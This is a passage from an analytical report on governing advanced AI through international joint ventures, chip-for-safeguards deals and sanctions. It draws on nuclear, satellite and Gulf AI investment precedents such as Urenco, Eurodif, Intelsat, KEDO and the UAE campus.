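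Joint ownership did not prevent the most damaging leak of nuclear technology since the 1940s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Within a week he visited the Almelo plant without official clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005). India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year he was assigned to translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

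Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. His laboratory adapted one of the German designs, and Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge parts to Iran, and later to Libya. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned because he had not received a proper summons.

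All three governments were supposed to approve any foreigner's access to the project, but the Dutch never asked the other two. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarises a British archive file, blames Dutch security for this and finds no sign that Khan took the job in order to spy. Laufer's chronology makes it harder to call his access an innocent mistake. Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, and American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the monitoring could continue.

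The partnership made the theft worse, because sharing technology had put German designs in a Dutch office. If the Netherlands had worked alone, Khan could still have stolen Dutch designs, but probably not German ones. An employee could copy the technology despite the unanimity rule, which could only stop governments from selling it.

Urenco's owners later separated ownership of the uranium plants from knowledge of the centrifuge designs. Since 2006 a different company, which Urenco owns jointly with a French firm, has held the designs and supplied centrifuges as "black boxes" that plant operators cannot look inside. When shareholders wanted to sell Urenco in 2013, the Dutch government asked for the power to dismiss directors and remove shareholders' voting rights. Strong public control over a dangerous technology can make shares in the company harder to sell, and potential buyers found these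 terms unattractive. No sale followed.

### Eurodif and Iran's billion-dollar loan

Eurodif, founded in 1973, had a simpler design. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for one enrichment plant in France and were entitled to some of its output. Only France knew how the key technology worked. A 1977 document quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* shows that Iran's stake was indirect. Iran owned 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's share of Eurodif was 10%.

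In 1974 the Shah of Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of the uranium it enriched, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries.

Iran broke off the arrangement after the 1979 revolution. The new government cancelled the contract and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at the time. It then demanded its loan back with interest. Eurodif wanted compensation for the cancelled programme, and Sofidif wanted payment of its bills. The judgment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* records that a Paris commercial court froze the money France owed Iran, provisionally put at nine billion francs.

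The debt then became part of a wider conflict. France and Iran reached a deal in October 1986, and French officials hoped Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon in return (The Christian Science Monitor, *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*). France repaid $330 million. In May 1987, Iran's parliament agreed to send the dispute to arbitration (MEES, *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*). That December, after an apparent deal over embassy staff, the French Foreign Ministry hinted at a second payment (MEES, *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan*, 1987). A final settlement at the end of 1991 brought the total repaid to Iran to $1.6 billion.

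By then Iran wanted enriched uranium again and asked for it under the old contract. Iran still owned its indirect share, but France refused, saying that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran has since used the episode to argue that it cannot rely on foreign fuel and must enrich its own uranium. The refusal may also have made Iran warier when Russia later offered a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil.

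The grievance is real, but it may not explain why Iran started its own programme. Laufer dates a suspected centrifuge deal between Iran and Khan to 1987, four years before the refusal that Arms Control Today describes. But Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* dates a French refusal to 1981, and if that is right, the grievance could have come before the deal.

Eurodif kept its technology secret much better than Urenco did. Iran owned part of the French plant for decades but did not learn from it how to enrich uranium. Iran's first centrifuges came from Khan's network and were based on Urenco's designs, although Iran had never owned any of Urenco.

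### Intelsat's votes and dividends

Communications satellites were less dangerous than uranium plants but also mattered to governments. In the early 1960s the United States wanted a global satellite system that would help it win influence in developing countries and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat worked.

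Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to technical information. Votes depended on expected use. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% under the first agreement. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to exactly the 8.5% those three countries held, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

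The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate, since they expected to be stronger later. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. New agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and gradually removed the American company Comsat as manager. The United States had given up long-term influence to quickly get the system it wanted.

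Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a valuable technology with its allies, but much weaker evidence about dangerous technology, because armed forces built their own secret satellites and Intelsat did not have to persuade anyone to stop building anything. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a draft treaty. Governments would own and oversee the project, unlike in Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding in a private company. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make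 it easier for China to join later.

The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

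Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside it. Countries that stayed out but respected the same limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. They would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

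The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, but hopes that a project with a monopoly and a long lead could slow down when the danger was greatest, even if only for a few months. The plan would limit AI development outside the project but, at least at first, speed it up inside. Urenco's members likewise agreed to work only through their joint company, which then kept growing. Governments that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars and expected profits might be reluctant to pause AI development.

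The proposal is tentative. Its author has become less sure that an international project is a good idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

### CERN for AI

Other proposals take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income and receive no dividends. Each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

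"CERN for AI" can mean several things. In "International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a joint safety research project with access to advanced models. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European laboratory to develop trustworthy AI. MAGIC, proposed in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would allow only one secure international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. It is closer to the Atomic Development Authority than to CERN, because it depends on secrecy and on banning everyone else from that work.

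A safety laboratory would be the easiest of these for countries to join because they could keep their own labs, but for the same reason it would not stop a race. MAGIC would stop a race if countries obeyed the ban. Neither needs to pay dividends, so members would have less financial reason to resist a pause than shareholders in an Intelsat-style project. But the lack of profits to share would make it harder to raise money and to persuade countries to give up their own programmes.

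### Whether a laggard would accept a minority share

The Soviet Union refused to give up its bomb project because it could build a bomb on its own, whereas Europe could not build its own satellite system and so accepted a small share in Intelsat. Even Europe did not stay satisfied with that arrangement. In the 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, and Washington insisted that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for Ariane, Europe's own rocket.

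The race model shows how large a share a laggard might want. Suppose the laggard places no value on a rival's success, has a 20% chance of winning alone, and thinks any winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Going alone is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10% of the prize, ignoring the cost. If the whole prize were money, a 10% share in a joint project that removed the risk of disaster would be worth the same. If only a fifth of the prize were money, the laggard would need a 50% share, unless votes or physical control gave it some of the rest.

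China has capable AI labs, so it is more like the Soviet Union in 1946 than Europe in 1964. Under Forethought's plan, if nearly every country were in good standing, China would receive only about 1% of the equity for respecting the limit. It could buy more, but the United States would keep its majority. Money alone would probably not persuade China to join, but it might accept if it believed that racing was extremely dangerous or that it was certain to lose. Smaller American allies would find the offer more attractive, and they have some bargaining power, since the Netherlands and others could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

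### Whether joint staffing spreads know-how

The IAEA experts concluded that the risk of the technology leaking grows with the partners' access to it. Eurodif kept its secrets by telling most of its owners very little, but Arms Control Today points out that this made it hard for those owners to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new technology. Joint ownership is meant to let partners watch each other, which they cannot do effectively without learning how the technology works. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants saw the same problem when they decided that inspectors must know as much as operators.

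Theft would probably be a worse problem for AI than for uranium enrichment. Someone who steals centrifuge blueprints still needs special metals and years of engineering, while someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it on enough ordinary AI chips. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. This would help protect a stored model, but the machines running it need usable weights, and researchers could still take home what they learned about the training methods.

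A project could restrict sensitive work to a few trusted countries, as Forethought proposes. Leaks among close allies would matter less, but China would then have little chance to check what the others were building. A black box might let partners confirm how much computing power the project used without seeing its methods. That might be enough to verify a cap on compute, but not to show that a model was safe.

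### When a partner becomes an enemy

Iran and France were on good terms when they founded Eurodif, but a revolution changed that within six years. Iran's money did not protect its interests, because France controlled both the plant and the money Iran had lent. France did not get a reliable customer either. The unpaid debt gave each government something to bargain with, and may have made their other disputes harder to settle.

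A partnership is easier to end when the shared technology is not dangerous. CERN stopped cooperating with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, which affected about 500 scientists. Russia was not a full member, and it could not seize the laboratory or turn its published research into a new weapon.

A split would be much more dangerous for an AGI project. Forethought proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving all the founders' leaders access to kill switches. This would make it harder for the US government to take over the project after AGI is built. The arrangement resembles the "strategic balance" of 1946, except that the founders could disable the machines, not just seize those on their own territory.

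How well a kill switch worked would depend largely on how many founders had to agree to use it. If one could act alone, a partner that turned hostile could threaten to shut down the whole project. If several had to agree, the United States might secure its machines before they agreed. Forethought also considers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would limit the damage from a hostile partner, but it would leave the United States with its own chips and anything it had already copied.

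## Investment and compute offered in return for safeguards

Governments can also bargain over a dangerous technology without jointly owning any of it. One side offers money, chips or access to technology, and the other accepts restraint, inspections or security rules. The two sides rarely deliver at the same time, so whichever goes first has to trust the other. Economists have a simple model of when that trust is reasonable.

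### When a promise is worth keeping

Oliver Williamson set out the hostage model in "Credible Commitments" (1983). Suppose a government has promised restraint. It would gain g by breaking the promise but would lose something worth h. This could be property within the other side's reach or a future payment that the other side can withhold. The government keeps its promise if:

h > g

If the other side has only a probability p of noticing the breach and acting on it, the condition becomes ph > g. A government that would gain $6 billion by cheating will not do so if it is certain to lose an asset worth $10 billion. If it has an even chance of getting away with it, its expected loss is only $5 billion, so it can expect a net gain of $1 billion from cheating.

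The side holding the asset may also be tempted to cheat by keeping it. Williamson therefore preferred hostages that are valuable to the giver but nearly useless to the holder. By that standard, cash and AI chips are poor hostages, because almost anyone can use them.

The timing of benefits also matters, because a government cannot lose a benefit that it has already received and can keep. Suppose a government is due $10 billion in ten equal payments and would gain $2.5 billion by cheating. With three payments left, it would lose $3 billion by cheating, so it keeps its promise. With two left, it would lose only $2 billion, so it cheats unless it expects more business afterwards.

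Raymond Vernon described a related problem for foreign investors, the *obsolescing bargain*, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host country offers good terms. After the company builds a mine, which it cannot move, the host can raise taxes, demand a new contract or seize the property. The company keeps some leverage if the host still needs its engineers, spare parts or customers. A supplier of AI chips keeps a fair amount of leverage, because chips become outdated within a few years and the host will want new ones.

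### Megatons to Megawatts

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had thousands of surplus warheads and a nuclear industry that could hardly pay its staff. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in 1991 that the United States buy the uranium from the warheads as reactor fuel. The two governments agreed to this in February 1993, and the programme became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

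Russia promised to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, until it could fuel a power station but not a bomb. USEC, an enrichment company that the US government owned until 1998, would buy the fuel over 20 years. The governments expected Russia to earn about $12 billion, but it earned about $17 billion. The last of more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel reached the United States in December 2013. The programme had supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

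Russia sent the fuel in batches and USEC paid for each batch as it arrived, so either side would have gained little by cheating and would have lost years of business. Russia needed the money, and American nuclear plants came to rely on the programme for about half their fuel. American monitors watched the dilution in Russia, and Russian monitors checked that the fuel did not go into American weapons.

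The deal still ran into trouble, but both governments evidently thought it was worth saving. Russia suspended deliveries in 1998 in a dispute over payment for part of the uranium. To settle it, the US government spent $325 million on uranium, and Western companies contracted to buy more. In 2000, when a Swiss company with claims against Russia threatened to seize the programme's assets, President Clinton issued an order protecting them.

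But the programme secured only modest restraint. Russia sold uranium it no longer needed and kept hundreds of tonnes more, so it never had to choose between the money and its nuclear deterrent. By contrast, a frontier lab that stopped training new models would give up something it still wanted.

### The reactors promised to North Korea

North Korea did have to give up something it wanted. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it would receive two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors, at an expected cost of $4.6 billion.

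Workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea about a secret programme to enrich uranium, which A. Q. Khan's network had helped to equip. KEDO stopped its oil shipments, and within a few months North Korea had expelled international inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and restarted the Yongbyon reactor. KEDO cancelled the project in 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October. KEDO had spent about $1.5 billion on the reactors, most of it South Korean money.

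The bargain kept the Yongbyon plant frozen for eight years, as inspectors confirmed. North Korea might otherwise have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs in that time, so the freeze was probably worth more than the cost of the oil.

The hostage model helps explain why the two deals ended so differently. Russia could lose payments it was already receiving, while North Korea mostly risked losing two reactors that it had good reason to think would never arrive. The US Congress disliked the deal, the oil often came late, and construction was years behind schedule. These doubts made the reactors a weak hostage, however valuable they would have been. North Korea also had much more to gain from cheating, since its leaders thought a bomb would help keep them in power.

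Russia's concessions were also harder to undo than North Korea's. Russia would have had to re-enrich its diluted uranium to use it in a warhead. North Korea kept its frozen reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. KEDO had put its money into foundations in North Korea. When its last workers left in January 2006, North Korea kept their vehicles and construction equipment, much as Vernon would have predicted.

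A pause in AI training resembles the Yongbyon freeze, because a lab could resume work almost immediately. Removing chips from a data centre and placing them under international guard would be more like diluting uranium, which is harder to reverse. Payments for restraint would be safer if they came in small instalments, each in return for a step that is hard to reverse.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

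The AI deals in the Gulf follow a similar pattern, offering benefits in return for promises. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Abu Dhabi company now developing the Stargate UAE campus. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud.

American officials had feared that G42 would pass technology to China. Around the time of the deal, G42 promised to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and said it had sold its Chinese investments, which included shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But according to press reports, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, took over the fund that had held them. Some of the investments may therefore have stayed with firms linked to the sheikh.

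The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" after consulting both governments. Despite its name, it is a contract between companies. Microsoft says it covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls, checks on customers and responsible use of AI, but the full text is not public.

Smith said in 2024 that Microsoft could enforce the assurances through arbitration in London and seek financial penalties. Microsoft might be reluctant to do so, because it does business through G42 and owns part of it, so a penalty would reduce the value of its own investment. In the hostage model, this reluctance would lower p, the chance that a breach leads to a loss. Microsoft also could not threaten to withhold the $1.5 billion once it had paid.

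Washington had a stronger threat because it could refuse to license chip exports. Microsoft itself needed licences to ship chips to its data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. The prospect of future licences probably did more than Microsoft's shareholding to keep G42 to its promises.

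### The American deal with the UAE

The two governments made a much larger bargain in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced the first gigawatt of the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Reuters' sources also said the UAE might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

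The UAE also accepted security conditions. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In a statement included in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the Emirati data centres. An American operator could see who was using the machines and would have to obey American law.

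Washington at first released the chips in stages. According to press reports in October 2025, it had approved some sales after the UAE planned matching investment. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, far fewer than the 500,000 a year under discussion. This staged approach was closer to Megatons to Megawatts than to KEDO, because each side could see what the other did before going further.

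In July 2026 the United States gave up much of that step-by-step control. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and approved American companies in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. Other buyers there still need one. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member of its new, favoured group of countries that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing reported diversion of technology to China and an alleged Emirati stake in a Trump-linked crypto company.

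But the rule now requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again for approval. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* adds that their approval expires automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department announces otherwise. The companies therefore have something valuable to lose if they break the rules before then. If they do become American, the US government will also be able to give them orders directly, as it did to Anthropic in June. Permanent approval that did not require them to become American would be weaker, because the government would have to act to withdraw it.

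By December 2026 the campus had two finished buildings for its first 200 megawatts, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That is 4% of the planned five gigawatts, so most of the deal has yet to be carried out and both sides still have a lot to lose. The UAE's side of the deal is harder to measure. Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register, but this includes aviation, metals and energy. There seems to be no public count of how much American data-centre capacity the UAE has paid for under the deal.

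The published conditions mainly aim to keep American technology away from China and other unapproved users. The framework mentions efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", and Microsoft's contract with G42 covers responsible use. Neither government has announced a limit on the capability of models trained at the campus, or a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities. The UAE made security promises in return for chips, but it is uncertain whether it would also accept limits on AI itself. It got better technology by giving up Chinese partners, whereas a limit on training would make the chips less useful.

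The same arrangements could still help a future safety agreement. If American operators already check their customers and keep records of who uses the machines, they could also report very large training runs. Washington could make such reporting a condition of the next chip sale, though so far it has used its leverage for other purposes.

### Data centres as targets in the Iran war

The Gulf deals also place expensive American assets within range of Iranian missiles. Those assets did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking Iran in February 2026, or Iran from firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. If investment abroad discourages war, in this case it did not make Washington cautious enough to hold back or give Iran enough reason to leave its neighbours alone.

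In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its location, which was not publicly known. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

This is poor evidence that assets abroad prevent conflict. It is not a decisive test, because most of the Abu Dhabi campus did not yet exist and the damaged buildings were a small part of Amazon's business. Washington might have been more careful if the campus had been running at five gigawatts. Iran's behaviour fits Nye's account of entanglement more clearly. Iran had no stake in the data centres, so it lost nothing directly by damaging them, and their American owners may have made them more attractive targets.

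The United States and the UAE remained aligned during the war. The July rule cites the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran as one reason for treating the country better. In October, an Nvidia executive said the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Opposition to Iran probably did more than shared investments to bring the two governments closer.

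The UAE is nevertheless changing the design. According to Reuters' sources, it will probably spread the later stages over several sites and is considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Dispersed and buried data centres would be safer from missiles, but they might be harder for foreign inspectors to find and count, which could make a compute limit harder to verify.

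### Why sharing technology can work when cash does not

The UAE is a customer rather than a rival in the race to build the most powerful AI. A leading country would find it harder to buy restraint from a close competitor. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), analyses that problem.

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge over many rounds. Research costs money and produces discoveries at random. It can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Each discovery has some chance of producing transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that gets it first and lasting harm to the other. The state that starts ahead is the leader, and the other is the laggard.

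Suppose the leader pays the laggard cash to stop its research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap between them grows. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not resume the race even without the payments, and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this, so it will start racing again while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too and has no reason to keep paying until then. The same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, so neither side agrees to the deal in the first place. Paying everything at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

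Now suppose the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard does no research, but the gap stays the same, so it could rejoin the race if the leader broke the deal. This threat deters the leader from breaking it. The laggard keeps its promise because it would otherwise lose access to future discoveries. In the hostage model, the laggard's h is the future stream of technology, much as Russia's was a future stream of payments.

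When the benefits of ordinary AI progress are fairly high, a sharing deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, and both accept the deal only when the gap is two. If those benefits are very high, there may be no gap at which both accept. In some cases, especially when discoveries come slowly, cash works and sharing does not.

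A deal can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are damaging enough. But the model depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as a unit of knowledge, and real AI research has no such unit. The deal also restrains only the laggard. The leader continues towards transformative AI, with fewer accidents and less competition, and once it gets there it has no further reason to share. This would reduce racing between states, but it is not an agreement to limit AI development.

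In the NPT, the main historical example, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts offered little in exchange, and many countries objected until the superpowers added guarantees of peaceful cooperation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

It is unclear how much the technology contributed to this restraint, since many members also relied on American or Soviet protection. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still debate whether the system has done more harm than good. The danger could be greater with AI, because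 civilian and military uses often depend on the same model.

### Benefits for countries that sign

Other researchers have proposed similar bargains for a wider group of countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading AI states could share: resources such as chips and data, access to finished models, and money from AI profits. These states could offer them only to countries that join a safety agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes precedents for this. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons helps its members use chemistry peacefully, and the IAEA does the same for nuclear energy.

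How easily a benefit can be withdrawn depends on its form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers whether members of an American-led project should use a model they had trained together through a central online service or receive copies of its weights. The project could cut off a rule-breaking country's access to the service, but it could not reliably take back copies of the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the same logic to hardware, proposing that serious violators could lose access to shared pools of compute.

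This conflicts with Stafford and Trager's result. A leader would rather offer online access, which it can withdraw. But online access, like cash, teaches the laggard little about building its own models, so the gap keeps growing. The laggard would rather have knowledge it can keep. Sharing older techniques in small instalments might satisfy both, because the laggard keeps what it has received but still has the next instalment to lose.

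A state's potential gain from cheating matters as much as the benefits of staying in the agreement. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an AI agreement is more stable if defecting first adds little to a state's chance of winning the race. Benefits worth a few billion dollars might be enough to keep a state in if cheating would gain it only a few weeks' lead, but would not be enough if it expected to gain lasting military superiority.

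Sharing could also make matters worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of technology could bring a laggard close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Helping such a country catch up could therefore remove a reason for caution.

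Benefit sharing looks most promising for countries that are not close to building frontier models. They have little to gain by staying outside an agreement and a lot to gain from better access to AI. If they joined, a developer trying to escape a compute limit would have fewer places to go. China would be much harder to persuade, whether it was offered shared benefits or a minority share in a joint project.

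The country offering the benefits must also be credible. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions even though inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. A government deciding whether to give up its own AI programme for access to American technology would remember that case and the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. It might reasonably ask for collateral in return, such as chips on its own soil or a stock of spare parts.

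## Cutting off capital and chips as a way to enforce an agreement

If a government broke an AI agreement, other countries could withdraw the benefits they had promised it for joining. They could also cut off access it had before the agreement, such as to their banks, investors, chips or AI models. The more a country depends on these, the more it would lose, so financial entanglement could provide the penalty an agreement needs. Governments have used economic penalties for a century, with mixed results.

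### How a network becomes a weapon

Hirschman explained the power that trade gives one country over another. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look instead at the networks that carry money, data and goods among many countries, and argue that a few governments can use their position in such a network to coerce everyone else.

A bank gains more from a payment network that already has many members, so newcomers join the largest one and make it larger. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, and members cannot easily leave unless many others do too. Each hub must obey the law of the country where it operates, usually the United States or a West European country. That country's government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which a guard can observe every inmate. It can also shut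 others out of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, including the central bank. Regaining access was one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

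A government also needs the legal power to use a hub. American agencies collected a lot of data from internet companies, but Farrell and Newman thought the US government lacked the legal power to make those companies exclude foreigners. The government also believed that an open internet served American interests. The June 2026 order to cut off Anthropic's foreign users suggests that this no longer holds for AI.

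Some markets, such as oil, have no hub and so many sellers that no government can control access. The market for advanced AI chips is more like SWIFT, because Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. But these companies are in three countries, so a complete cut-off requires their governments to cooperate. Similarly, the United States might have struggled to use SWIFT against Iran if the EU had firmly opposed it.

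### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). They examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and split some of them by goal or target to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 70 observations, or 34%. A result of 9 means only that the country partly achieved its goal and that sanctions made a modest contribution.

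Sanctions worked 51% of the time when the goal was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner. They worked about 30% of the time when the goal was to change a government, weaken its armed forces or make it reverse a major policy. Getting a country to report AI accidents might count as a modest goal, but getting it to stop a training run that its leaders consider vital to national security would be more like the harder goals.

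Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition of the study counted as successes. Pape accepted only five. In 18 of the others, direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute. In eight, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six did not meet Pape's definition of economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, and that governments can find substitutes or shift the burden onto domestic opponents.

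Pape and Hufbauer and colleagues disagree partly because Pape asks whether sanctions can succeed by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether they help. Whether they help is more relevant to an AI agreement, since the countries enforcing it would presumably use diplomacy and inducements too. But Pape's point about force matters when the target is hostile. Hufbauer and colleagues found only nine successes against hostile countries, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it.

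Narrow penalties may work less often than broad ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) estimates that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time, but that most targeted sanctions, such as bans on luxury goods or restrictions on particular industries, succeed only about 20% of the time. A chip embargo is also narrow because it targets one industry, but few other industries matter as much to a country that wants to build frontier AI.

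### Threats and imposed sanctions

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose may make sanctions look less effective than they are. A country will probably concede before sanctions begin if it expects them to hurt more than conceding would, so the sanctions that governments do impose will mostly fall on the countries least likely to give in.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) tested this idea on 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade, labour standards or the environment. These disputes follow official procedures, so the threats are easier to find than those diplomats make in private. The target made significant concessions in 66.7% of the cases that ended at the threat stage and 41.7% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

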